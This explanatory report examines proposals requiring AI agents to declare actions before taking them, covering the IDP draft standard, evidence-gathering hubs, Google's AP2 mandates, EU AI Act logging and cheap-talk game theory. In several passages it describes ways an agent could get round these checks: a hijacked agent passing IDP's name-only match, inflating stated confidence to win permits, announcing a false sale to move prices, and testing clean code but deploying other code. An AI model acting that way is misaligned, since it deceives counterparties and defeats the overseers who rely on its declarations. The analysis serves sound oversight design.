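# Requiring autonomous agents to declare their intended actions in advance

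## What does it mean for an agent to declare its actions in advance?

An AI agent is a software system that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal with little or no human approval of each step. Companies already use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents, and these agents are starting to deal with other companies' agents. Some researchers and technical standards writers propose requiring agents to state their actions before taking them, so that others can check the plan, work around it or object.

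Duties of this kind are older than AI. Pilots file flight plans, power generators submit schedules of their planned output, and in South Korea the directors and large shareholders of a listed company must announce big trades in its shares weeks ahead. The hard case is a person or program that gains by misleading whoever reads the declaration.

### Agents, principals and declarations

Most agents today run on a large language model, a system that generates text in response to text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a loop in which the model works out the next step, the surrounding software (the harness) carries it out through a tool such as a database or a browser, and the model takes in the result before working out another step. The harness is the obvious place to require a declaration, since the model's actions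 usually pass through it. But the loop also makes it difficult to declare actions far in advance. The model chooses each step based on the last result, so an agent may not yet have the plan it will be following two hours later. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that the same agent can take different routes when given the same task twice, and that a route can take anywhere from a few steps to thousands.

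The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that agents have no legal standing. A fine for a false declaration therefore has to fall on the principal or on some other person or company behind the software. This matters because a declaration can go wrong in two ways. The principal may instruct the agent to mislead, or the principal may be honest but the agent may misinterpret its instructions, so that the declaration accurately describes what the principal wants but not what the agent does.

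A declaration is an agent's statement of what it is going to do, made before it acts. People often confuse declarations with three other things.

A permission settles what an agent may do, whereas a declaration would state which of those things it is about to do. An agent permitted to read a customer database and send email could leak the database, and as Kaptein and colleagues observe, ordinary access control cannot distinguish the harmless use of those two permissions from the harmful one. *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), a draft internet standard for such declarations, distinguishes authorisation from declaration by direction, with authorisation passing from the human to the agent and a declaration passing from the agent to the software that polices it.

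An identity record shows whose agent it is, but not what the agent will do next. Chan and colleagues compare linking an agent to a legal person with putting a licence plate on a car. The plate helps the police find the driver after a crash.

A log records what an agent did. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) assesses identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to keep track of agents, and an operator could adopt all three without any agent ever stating a plan. Declarations and logs do work well together. In *EPISTEME* (2026), a design for coding agents, the model must state what type of act each command is and the reason for it. The harness rejects badly formed declarations. Otherwise, it runs the command, compares the files before and after, and records the declaration in a journal next to the effects it observed. If an agent declared a command to be a harmless inspection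 and a file then vanished, the journal would show both the declaration and the missing file. It would not prevent the loss, because the harness compares the declaration with the effects only after the command has run.

### Five choices that define a duty

South Korea's rule for company insiders is a useful example because it settles every choice explicitly. The Financial Services Commission's *Insider Transactions of Listed Companies Subject to the Prior Disclosure Requirement* (2024) describes the rule. An insider must disclose the expected price, volume and trading period at least 30 days before the trade, and must finish trading within 30 days of the expected opening date. The amount may differ from the plan by up to 30 percent. The insider may withdraw the plan only for certain reasons, and otherwise faces a fine.

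A rule could require an agent to declare individual actions, a whole plan, its purpose, or the algorithm by which it will choose its actions. A single action is often too small a unit. Reading a database is innocuous, but reading it and then emailing an outsider may be a leak, and Kaptein and colleagues stress that nobody can see the violation by inspecting either step alone. This is a reason to require the whole plan, but agents keep revising their plans. The Financial Services Commission's *Ex-ante Disclosure Rule to be Introduced for Insider Transactions* (2022), an earlier outline of the Korean rule, listed the purpose of the trade along with its price, volume and period. A regulator can check the declared volume against the trading record but has no comparable way to check a motive. Declaring the algorithm is in one sense the fullest disclosure, but the recipient may still be unable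 to predict what the agent will do tomorrow, because that depends on data nobody has yet.

An agent can declare its actions to the public, to its counterparties (those on the other side of a deal or in the path of a movement), to the operator who runs it, or to a regulator. With a wider audience, more people can object to the planned action or exploit it. For example, someone who learns of a large planned sale can sell first and profit from the fall in price, a practice known as front-running.

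Lead time is the interval between the declaration and the action. In *EPISTEME* it is close to zero. In Korea, insiders must announce their sales at least 30 days before they start, and they then have up to 30 days to finish, so some sales may come two months after the announcement. A long lead time gives recipients time to respond, but it also reduces what economists call option value, the benefit to the declarer of being free to drop or change a plan after learning more.

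Tolerance is how far an action may differ from its declaration without counting as a breach. If the Korean margin applied to a planned sale of 50,000 shares, any sale of 35,000 to 65,000 shares would comply. Drone traffic uses a different measure. *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM* (Xue, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) explains that under the industry standard, an operator declares blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time, and the flight should conform to them to a minimum level, typically 95 percent. Some tolerance is needed because a gust of wind could otherwise cause a breach, but a declaration with too much tolerance excludes almost nothing.

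The last part of a declaration requirement is what happens when an agent departs from its declared plan. The Korean rule excuses an insider who withdraws because of death, bankruptcy, delisting or a suspension of trading, and it also accepts market swings that threaten a significant loss. That last excuse is generous, since sellers most want to reconsider when the price is falling. The fine can reach two ten-thousandths of the company's market value, up to 2 billion won, so the maximum stops rising once a company is worth 10 trillion won. The 2022 outline distinguished three kinds of breach: failing to disclose, disclosing false information and failing to follow the plan. Drone traffic systems can respond to a departure differently. When a drone strays, a monitoring service adds new blocks of airspace to the drone's declaration, covering where it is now likely to go, and shares them so that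 others can keep clear. This correction is useful whether or not anyone is to blame.

### Notice, filing for approval and commitment

The same declaration can have very different force depending on how these choices are combined. Suppose an agent that manages a fund's portfolio declares that it will sell 50,000 shares tomorrow between 10 and 11 o'clock.

A declaration that serves only as a notice informs others but binds nobody. Suppose a trading agent posts a plan to sell shares at ten o'clock, where other traders can read it. If the price drops at five to ten and the agent sells nothing, it has broken no rule. A buyer who had set cash aside for those shares bears any loss from relying on the post.

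If the declaration is a filing for approval, someone, perhaps the fund's risk officer, must accept it before the sale can go ahead. Chan and colleagues call the system for doing this an oversight layer. It consists of a monitoring system that detects when an action needs outside intervention and an interface through which a person or another trusted system can add information or reject the action. Approval does not oblige the agent to sell, so a trader who relied on the approved filing could be as disappointed as one who relied on the notice. Someone also has to decide what happens if the risk officer has not replied by ten o'clock.

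When a declaration is a commitment, the declarer loses something by departing from it. For example, the fund could place $20,000 in escrow with a neutral third party and forfeit it unless the agent sells between 45,000 and 55,000 shares within the hour. If the agent could get 30 cents more per share by waiting until the afternoon, the gain on 50,000 shares would be $15,000. That is less than the deposit, so the fund does better if the agent sells as declared. At 50 cents more per share, the gain is $25,000, and the fund does better to break the commitment and forfeit the deposit. The deposit therefore favors the declared plan only when waiting would gain less than 40 cents a share.

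Chan and colleagues list other devices that could serve the same purpose, including ordinary legal contracts and smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that transfer money automatically when set conditions are met. A smart contract needs a reliable digital source for the facts it depends on, which is easy enough to find for a share sale but much harder for something like the condition of a building. They also warn against relying only on the agent's own programming to enforce a commitment, because the user can shut the agent down.

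Real duties mix these forms. The Korean disclosure reads like a notice to the market, but it is also a commitment because an insider who departs from the disclosed plan can be fined. The strength of that commitment depends on how the fine compares with what the insider could gain by departing.

### What a declaration is for

Rule-makers have had three purposes in view, and each calls for a different recipient and a different lead time.

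The simplest purpose of declaring actions in advance is to avoid collisions. If two drones are on course to collide, their operators need to know while one of the drones can still change its route. Neither operator gains by hiding its route from the other. Each declaration has to reach the other operators, but only early enough for them to replan.

Even here, a declaration's value depends on whether everyone else nearby conforms to theirs, and Xue and colleagues calculated how fast that value falls as traffic increases. They assumed that declared airspace prevents every collision while all the declarations remain valid, and that a single invalid one removes the whole benefit. If one flight in every *x* strays from its declaration and *m* flights take place in an hour, the chance that the protection holds is about (1 − 1/(2*x*)) raised to the power *m*(*m* − 1). The exponent grows with the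 number of pairs of aircraft, so the protection weakens quickly as flights are added. If the collision risk is one in 10,000 without coordination and the target is one in 10 million, about one flight in 1,000 can stray when there are two flights an hour, but only one in about 45,000 when there are ten. The all-or-nothing assumption is harsh, but declarations would still lose value in heavier traffic without it.

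A second purpose is to let an overseer stop harm. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagine an agent that is asked to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. A declaration one minute before the purchase would have been enough if it reached someone with the power to refuse, and telling the general public would have added nothing. The lead time should therefore be as long as the reviewer needs to understand the action. But reviewers have limited attention, and Shavit and colleagues worry that a user who must approve many decisions quickly will approve them without scrutiny. They suggest a ledger of past actions as a lighter measure that can cover more actions, but say that actions reviewed only afterwards should be easier to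 reverse.

The third purpose is to remove an unfair information advantage. A director who knows that bad results are coming can sell shares to people who do not. Fried (1998), in *Reducing the Profitability of Corporate Insider Trading Through Pretrading Disclosure*, proposed that insiders disclose their trades beforehand, so that the market could react before they traded. The disclosure has to reach the whole market early enough for prices to move, or for the hidden news to come out by itself, so a minute's warning to a supervisor would achieve very little.

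A duty to declare that suits one purpose can do damage when applied to another. Announcing trades publicly 30 days ahead removes a director's head start over other investors, but for a pension fund with no inside knowledge, it mostly lets others trade ahead of the fund. The Korean rule exempts pension funds, banks and similar investors because they are considered to have stronger internal controls and to be unlikely to misuse inside information.

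The purposes also differ in how much the declarer wants to be believed. A drone operator usually does, since a false route endangers its own aircraft. An insider may not, since the duty to declare is meant to reduce its profits. An agent trading in a market may gain more from a false declaration than from none, because it knows its plan better than anyone who receives the declaration. It could announce a sale of 50,000 shares, wait for nervous holders to push the price down, and then buy. If questioned, its principal could say that the agent had meant to sell but circumstances changed, and the trading record would fit either account. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified, and Reid and colleagues count it among the ways an agent can exploit a counterparty's trust.

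## Who has proposed this for AI agents, and how would it work?

The most literal proposal is Sato's Intent Declaration Primitive, which requires an agent to file a declaration before every action. Other proposals rely less on the agent's own statements. One requires the agent to collect evidence from independent services before it may act. Google and Mastercard have developed ways for a customer to sign the instruction that a shopping agent must follow. Policy writers have mostly asked for agents to be registered and for humans to approve their riskier actions.

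### A declaration before every step

The Intent Declaration Primitive is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The task force has not endorsed it. Version 04, which Sato published on 10 June 2026, explains the fields most fully. In version 05, dated 30 June, Sato changed some important rules, including what happens when an agent departs from its declaration. Version 05 expires on 30 December 2026 unless a newer version replaces it.

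The scheme places an enforcement component between the agent and the systems it acts on. To take an action, the agent sends the component a single request containing the action, the agent's credential and a declaration. The component rejects any request that lacks a declaration. Otherwise it signs the declaration and writes it to a tamper-evident log, in which any later alteration would show, before applying the operator's access rules. If the rules allow the action, it goes ahead, and the component records the result and compares it with the declaration. Logging the declaration before the action stops the agent from inventing a reason after it knows the outcome.

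The record below is an invented example built from the draft's required fields, for an agent that handles refunds at an online shop.

| Field | Invented entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| `idp_id` | a random identifier | Names this declaration, so that nobody can reuse it |
| `session_id` | a random identifier | Ties the declaration to the agent's current session |
| `so_id` | the identifier of the customer's order | Names the object the agent will act on |
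| `mandate_id` | the identifier of the agent's credential | Shows which permission the agent relies on |
| `step_sequence` | 7 | Gives the action's place in the session |
| `requested_action` | IssueRefund | Names the action |
| `declared_goal` | "Return a duplicate charge to the customer" | States the goal in up to 500 characters |
| `reasoning_basis` | RULE_BASED: "Two identical charges within one minute, so the refund rule applies" | Gives a type of reason and up to 1,000 characters of explanation |
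| `confidence_level` | 0.93 | Gives the agent's own estimate, from 0 to 1, that the action is appropriate |
| `hem_urgency` | NONE | States whether a person should decide first |
| `timestamp` | 1 December 2026, 10:15:00 UTC | Gives the time of the declaration |

The agent picks the type of reason from a list: following a rule, drawing its own inference, obeying an instruction, gathering information, moving a larger mission to its next stage, or retrying after a refusal. If it is retrying, it must explain what has changed since the last attempt. If the agent sets the urgency field to REQUIRED, the component holds the action until a person decides, even if the access rules would have allowed it.

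Sato works through a payment that uses several of these features. An agent asks to make a payment and the component refuses. In a second declaration, the agent explains that the amount is above what it may pay alone and asks for a human decision. After a person approves, the agent files a third declaration with the approval as its reason, and the payment goes through. The log then has nine entries, from which an auditor could see that the approval came before the money moved. The second declaration is a filing for approval, while a routine declaration is closer to a notice with a very short lead time. It goes to the operator's software and whoever later reads the log, but not to anyone on the other side of the payment.

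A step-by-step declaration gives a reader little idea of where the steps are heading. Version 05 partly addresses this by adding a declaration for the whole session, in which the agent states the outcome it expects and any fallback plan. The component confirms that the outcome lies within the agent's permissions and signs it before the session starts. Sato requires this declaration for the highest of three classes of agent. However, an outcome such as "Order refunded", which the component can check, leaves open almost everything the agent might do to reach it.

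### What the check compares

In the final conformance check, the component compares only the names of the declared and executed actions, character by character. The check does not cover the declared goal, reason or confidence figure.

If the refund agent were hijacked, it could send $900 to an accomplice's card and still pass the check. It would declare `IssueRefund`, with the goal of returning a duplicate charge, and then issue a refund, so the names would match. The required fields don't include the amount or the recipient. An agent could enter them as optional metadata, but the component records metadata without interpreting it. The Korean rule for insiders limits how far the amount may differ from the plan, whereas the draft requires an action's name to match exactly but sets no limit on its size. The operator's access rules might well cap refunds at $100, but that cap wouldn't depend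 on a declaration.

Mismatches should be rare, because the agent must use the same name for an action in its declaration and in its request for permission. Sato lists three ways one could arise: a programming error, someone compromising the agent after it files its declaration, and an agent exploiting the short gap between filing and acting. A dishonest agent can do harm without a mismatch if it can describe a harmful action by its correct name. Sato acknowledges the general problem, writing that the record captures declared intent but "does not verify it", and argues that the scheme is valuable because it creates a permanent record before the agent acts.

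Version 05 also weakened the response to a mismatch. Version 04 required the component to raise a critical alert and stop the session until a person had dealt with it, whereas version 05 requires only a warning alert. That may suit operators who run thousands of sessions, but if nobody reads the warning, the mismatch has no consequences for the agent or its principal.

A more serious difficulty is that the declaration can influence whether the agent gets permission. One of Sato's sample access rules allows a payment only if the agent's stated basis is an instruction, and another lets the agent close a booking only if its stated confidence is at least 0.8. An agent trained to complete tasks gains by giving whichever answer gets it permission. Version 05 makes that answer easier to find because, after a refusal, the component must tell the agent which declared values would have produced a permit.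 The sample guidance names a confidence of 0.75 or above. Elsewhere in the same version, Sato warns implementers not to reveal such thresholds, and it is hard to see how they could follow both instructions.

Version 05 adds a statistical test to catch inflated confidence. The component checks a window of at least ten declarations and raises a warning if refusals and referrals to a human exceed 40 percent of the high-confidence ones. An agent that declares 0.9 ten times and is refused five times would trigger the warning. The test misses inflated confidence when the component permits the actions, so an agent that declares 0.9 ten times and gets ten permits would not trigger it, even if its actual confidence was 0.5 each time. Sato limits the damage by forbidding operators to grant extra privileges on stated confidence alone.

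The draft has three conformance levels, which differ in how well they protect the log. At Level 1, the enforcement component is a library inside the agent's own software, so an agent or operator who controls that software might suppress entries. Level 2 moves the component to a separate process and keeps the signing key out of the agent's reach. At Level 3, the component runs in a protected area of the processor, and outsiders can obtain cryptographic evidence of what software runs there. In version 04, Sato also requires operators at Levels 2 and 3 to register session records with an outside transparency service, which makes a missing record easier to notice.

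The level matters in a dispute because Level 2 protects the log from the agent but much less from a company that runs both the agent and the component, like the dishonest principal in section 1. At Level 3, such a company would struggle to deny what its agent had declared. The declaration could still be false at any level.

Another Internet-Draft, *Agent Interaction & Delegation Protocol (AIDP)* (Vandoulas, 2026), sets out a life cycle for an agent's stated intent that includes points where a person must approve.

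### Evidence from someone other than the agent

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes controlling AI agents the way institutions control doctors. A doctor can prescribe a controlled drug only if other bodies confirm that her licence is valid and that the patient's records and other medicines have been checked, but nobody monitors her thoughts while she decides. Similarly, an AI agent could plan however it likes, but it would hold no credentials for certain high-risk actions and would have to obtain signed evidence before a central hub allowed one.

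The main example is software deployment. An agent that has finished a new feature declares to the hub that it intends to release the feature to customers. The hub returns a random identifier and a list of the evidence required. The agent takes the identifier to three separate services, one that runs the automated tests, one that tracks human code review and one that scans for security flaws. Each service signs its findings together with the identifier and an expiry time. In the example, the testing service confirms that the tests passed and that they exercise 94.2 percent of the code.

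The agent brings these statements back to the hub. The hub checks that each signature belongs to the right service, that each statement carries this request's identifier, that none has expired and that none is missing. Then it applies a fixed policy:

- the tests passed and cover at least 80 percent of the code
- at least two reviewers approved the change, and no review comments remain unresolved
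- the scan found no vulnerabilities of critical or high severity

If the scan finds even one high-severity flaw, the hub rejects the request. The policy does not consider the agent's reasons or confidence. The agent also cannot reuse an earlier clean scan, because that scan has a different identifier. If every check passes, the hub either deploys the software itself or gives the agent a token that permits only that action. The hub records the decision and the evidence in a log that an outsider can check again from the start.

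This scheme relies on the agent's declaration much less than Sato's draft does. The declaration selects which list of evidence applies, and the facts come from services that gain nothing from the release. This is an improvement when the agent has a motive to mislead, because a false claim that the tests passed would not count without the testing service's signature. Salfeld-Nebgen has published a working prototype, but the paper illustrates the scheme with examples and does not measure how it performs under attack.

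The testing service's sample statement contains the identifier, the test result and the coverage figure, but nothing that shows which version of the code the service tested. An agent could therefore submit a clean version for testing and then deploy another one. A real system would need every service to sign a fingerprint of the exact code, and the hub would have to compare that fingerprint with the code it deploys.

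Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges a larger limit, which is that the hub can establish that the conditions for a declared action hold, but not that the human principal wanted the action. An agent could request a properly tested release for the wrong reason, or divide a harmful project into steps that each pass the hub's checks. Salfeld-Nebgen compares this to a doctor writing a valid prescription for an illegitimate purpose, and recommends supplementing the hub with human review of unusual patterns.

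The scheme also depends on services keeping their signing keys secure, because anyone who steals a key can sign false statements. Each statement expires because a licence can be revoked in the minutes between the check and the action. Someone has to list the high-risk actions in advance, and an agent remains free to do anything not on the list. Collecting each piece of evidence takes time, so the method makes sense for releasing software or prescribing opioids but would be a nuisance for routine email.

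### Signed instructions for purchases

Payment companies face a more easily defined version of the same problem. Shops and banks usually assume that the customer is there to approve a card payment. If an agent buys something while the customer is asleep, the shop and the bank need another way to know that the customer agreed, and the customer needs a way to object if the agent bought the wrong thing.

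Google has proposed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of an authorisation. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Each can be open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, referring to one particular purchase.

Suppose a customer wants a certain pair of running shoes for no more than $120, from either of two shops. The agent drafts the open mandates. The customer can restrict the items and merchants in AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, and can limit the amount, the payee, the means of payment and the total budget for repeated purchases in its *Payment Mandate*. The customer reads the limits and signs on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model. The signed mandates also specify the agent's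 cryptographic key, so that another agent cannot use them.

When one of the shops offers the shoes at $110, it signs a statement of the items and the price. The agent then signs closed mandates for that purchase, which include a fingerprint of the shop's statement so nobody can attach them to a different sale. The shop checks the fingerprint and the limits on items and merchants. The credential provider, which holds the customer's payment details, checks the limits on payment before it releases anything, and would refuse if the price were $140. These checks have to run in ordinary code because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker.

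In the terms of section 1, the open mandate is closer to a permission than a declaration, because the customer gives it to the agent. The closed mandate is a declaration, in which the agent tells the shop and the payment companies exactly what it is about to buy. They compare this with the customer's limits before the sale completes. The price and the item are both available in digital form, so the comparison covers far more of the action than Sato's check of the action's name.

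Under AP2, the agent should also show each recipient only the limits that recipient has to check. The shop can therefore verify the sale without learning that the customer would have paid $120.

The mandates cannot show that the agent chose well. If the second shop had the same shoes for $90, the purchase at $110 would still pass every check because it was below the customer's price limit. It would pass even if the company behind the agent earned a commission from the first shop. A customer could write tighter limits, but only by doing more of the shopping the agent was meant to take over.

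Drafting the mandate is another weak point. The agent works out what the customer wants and writes the limits, but AP2 does not specify the details of that step. If the agent has misunderstood, the mistake appears on the trusted surface, and a hurried customer may sign it. AP2 offers a safer mode for customers who are present, in which they see and approve the final basket themselves. To prevent one authorisation from being used for several purchases, AP2 also forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. This rule applies to the shopping agent, so the payment companies would need their own way to catch an agent that ignored it.

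Mastercard developed a companion format with Google. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised an agent to do, which shops and card issuers can check for themselves. The project's public description, *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, labels the specification a draft at version 0.1. The two companies have contributed their work to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. Its chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, explains that AP2 covers how the parties define and communicate consent, and Verifiable Intent covers how they prove it later.

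Proof matters most in a dispute. If a customer says she never ordered the shoes, the mandates and receipts together can show what she signed and what the shop offered. They do not determine who bears the loss, and AP2 does not cover the procedure for resolving disputes.

### Registration and human approval

Policy proposals tend to call for declarations about an agent before it is deployed, and for human approval of a few kinds of action afterwards. In a 2025 report on AI agents, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, proposed requiring developers of highly capable agents to register them with the US government under an "Autonomy Passport". It also called for people to keep control of high-consequence decisions. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises companies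 to restrict the tools and data an agent can reach, and to set checkpoints that require human approval, for example before an irreversible action.

With registration, the developer makes the declaration to a public authority. A register can show that an agent exists, what its developer says it is for and who is responsible for it, which gives the authority someone to penalise. But the developer files the entry long before the agent receives a particular task, so the entry reveals very little about what the agent will do during that task.

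A list of pre-approved actions goes further, because an operator can compare each action with it. If the list allows refunds of up to $100, software can block a refund of $900. But it would still allow nine refunds of $100 to the same card unless there were also a limit on the total.

Approval at a checkpoint lets a person look at the actual case, but much depends on what that person sees. If the agent writes the summary, the reviewer is approving the agent's account of the action, which may be wrong or slanted. AP2's trusted surface is a better model because, in its safer mode, the customer sees the basket the shop has signed. An operator could do the same for other actions by showing the reviewer the exact command, recipient and amount, taken directly from the software that will carry out the action.

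### The law in force

No law now in force appears to require AI agents in general to declare their actions in advance. Sato nonetheless presents the Intent Declaration Primitive as a way to meet the existing record-keeping rule in the European Union's AI Act. In version 05, he calls a declaration for each action "the technical specification that satisfies this requirement".

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems are mainly those used in listed sensitive areas, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and those that serve as safety components in regulated products. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and follow its operation in use. Article 12 does not mention goals, reasons or confidence, and it does not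 require a system to announce anything in advance, so a company could comply by logging events only after they happen.

Sato's records would also not always be enough. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Those logs must give the start and end of each use, the reference database searched, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Sato's required fields do not include the database, the matching input or the verifiers, so an operator would have to add them to meet the legal minimum.

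Sato was more cautious in version 04, rating Level 1 insufficient for high-risk systems unless the operator also registered its records externally, judging that Level 2 should satisfy Article 12 in most cases, and stating that the draft made no representation about legal compliance. Version 05 drops much of this caution. It calls Level 3 "required" for high-risk systems wherever the hardware is available, although the Act contains no such requirement. It also refers to risk classes under Article 9, which deals with risk management and does not classify systems.

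*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes a reasonable argument that ordinary logs fall short of the law's purpose when people and AI systems work together. Failures in such work are often partly caused by confused delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, and a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls may miss these causes. Sato's records would help in part, since they show when an agent asked for a human decision and what happened next. They would show less about whether the person understood the request. The argument is about how to read Article 12, and no court has to settle it soon.

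The duty does not apply yet. The EU published an amending regulation on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement of the high-risk rules the regulation's most consequential change. Article 12 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed sensitive areas, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products.

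Older duties to declare actions in advance can apply to an agent through its principal. The Korean rule applies to the insider, so a director who told a software agent to sell a large holding would presumably still have to announce the sale first. Private rules may also come before legislation. A card network can decline a payment without a valid mandate, and Mastercard has said it will build Verifiable Intent into its service for agent payments.

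## When does a self-interested agent have reason to declare truthfully?

A self-interested agent has reason to declare truthfully if it does better when others hold accurate beliefs about its plans, or if it loses something by making a false declaration. A signed log can prove what the agent declared, but it provides neither reason. Economists have modeled both, and the models have exact solutions for simple situations.

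### When both sides want the same thing

Suppose two delivery drones are approaching the same crossing, and each can fly at 100 or 120 metres. They collide if they choose the same altitude, and otherwise both get through. One drone announces that it will fly at 120. The message is cheap talk, but the other drone can still rely on it. If it believes the message, it will fly at 100, and the sender then does best by flying at 120 as announced. A sender that planned to fly at 100 would gain nothing by announcing 120, because a drone that believed it would also fly at 100 and hit the sender.

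*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) identifies two properties that together make a declaration of intent highly credible. The declaration is self-committing if the sender has reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the sender wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

Even drones with identical interests can fail to coordinate if both declare at once. They may both announce 120 metres, then both switch to 100 and be no better off, which Farrell and Rabin call a "sidewalk shuffle". More rounds of messages would fix this, but drones on a collision course may not have time for them, so a rule about which one declares first would help. The rule matters more if both prefer 120 metres, perhaps because the wind is lighter there, since each then has a reason to hold out for it.

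The second drone need not listen, either. If it ignores all messages, the sender may as well send random ones, and if the messages are random, the second drone is right to ignore them. Neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium, which economists call a babbling equilibrium. One always exists, though Farrell and Rabin find it absurd to expect it between people who share a language and have no reason to lie. A common declaration format can serve as a shared language for software by letting the recipient understand the message, but it gives the recipient no reason to believe it.

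### The stag hunt

A declaration can be self-committing without being self-signalling. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between hunting stag, which takes both of them, and hunting rabbits, which either can do alone. Farrell and Rabin use the payoffs below, with those of one hunter, Artemis, listed first.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
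| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose Artemis announces that she will hunt stag. If Calliope believes her, Calliope will hunt stag too, and Artemis then gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it. But even if Artemis means to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to believe her, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that the announcement conveys nothing, since Artemis would make it whatever she intended. Trusting her is risky for Calliope, who does better hunting stag only if the chance that Artemis will do so is above seven in eight.

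Farrell and Rabin found this argument strong but suspected that talk would help anyway. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with students in Barcelona, using three sets of payoffs, one of them the table above multiplied by ten. One player in each pair wrote down an intended choice, and then both players chose. After a message promising cooperation, both cooperated in 282 of 315 cases, or about 90 percent. Without messages, both cooperated 16 percent of the time.

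The order of the choice and the message mattered. When senders had to choose before writing the message, they still promised cooperation in 147 of 180 cases, but both players cooperated after only 68 of those promises. The payoffs do not explain the difference. Charness suggests that the reversed order made the sender's self-interest easier to see. Under Sato's draft, an agent sends its declaration in the same request as the action, so it too has already chosen when it declares.

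Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, got results closer to Aumann's prediction. Both players sent messages, and after both had announced cooperation, they cooperated only half the time. They cooperated 96 percent of the time in a similar game where a player who intended to play safe did not care what the other did. When Charness ran a game with the same payoffs as the first but one-way messages, both players cooperated in 101 of 120 cases, so the two-way format may partly explain the low cooperation in the 1997 study.

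Talk accomplishes much less in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. A promise to cooperate is then neither self-committing, since the sender would still rather defect if believed, nor self-signalling, since the sender wants to be believed whether or not they plan to cooperate. In an experiment in Barcelona, senders promised to cooperate 71 times out of 90 and broke 64 of those promises.

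Language models also respond to talk in the stag hunt. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different models play a four-player version. When each could send a single non-binding word, cooperation rose from zero to 96.7 percent. In a harder game, where players contributed to a common pot and could punish one another, messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 percent, but average payoffs fell from 184 to 128 tokens. Agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. An agent that declares its plan truthfully can therefore end up worse off than one that stays silent.

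The theory assumes that each player chooses the action that benefits it most, but some language models don't behave this way. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, ran four small models through ten-round games. Without messages, agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8 percent of the time on average, and two of the models alternated almost every round, even in games where one action was always better. With messages, the average fell to 18.9 percent. Declaring a plan seems to have made these agents more consistent, a benefit the theory leaves out because it assumes agents are already consistent.

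### When interests differ a little

An agent often wants the recipient of its declaration to be slightly wrong. Suppose an agent knows what fraction of a shared computer cluster its job will need tomorrow, and every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A scheduler reads the agent's declaration and reserves capacity. The scheduler wants to reserve exactly what the job needs, while the agent wants 0.1 more as a cushion. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the amount reserved and the amount it wanted. The difference between the amounts they want is the bias, *b*, which is 0.1 here.

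An exact declaration is not credible here. If the scheduler believed every figure, an agent that needed 0.5 would declare 0.6. If the scheduler responded by subtracting 0.1, the agent would declare 0.7. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in equilibrium the agent reveals only which of several intervals its need falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected errors in the proof and confirmed the theorem.

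With a bias of 0.1, the agent can convey at most two messages, "low" for needs below 0.3 and "high" for needs above it. The scheduler reserves the midpoint of the interval, which is 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". An agent that needs 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both reservations. An agent that needs 0.2 wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so it truthfully declares "low". An agent that needs 0.35 wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it also tells the truth and declares "high". Exaggerating no longer helps the agent because the only larger reservation is much too large.

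The agent at the dividing point *t* must be indifferent, so *t* + *b* must lie halfway between the reservations *t*/2 and (1 + *t*)/2. Solving gives *t* = 1/2 − 2*b*, which is 0.3 when *b* is 0.1. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. When *b* is 0.1, three intervals would need lengths of *x*, *x* + 0.4 and *x* + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 even if *x* is zero. *N* messages are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. A bias of 0.01 therefore allows at most seven messages, and a bias of 0.25 or more allows no informative message.

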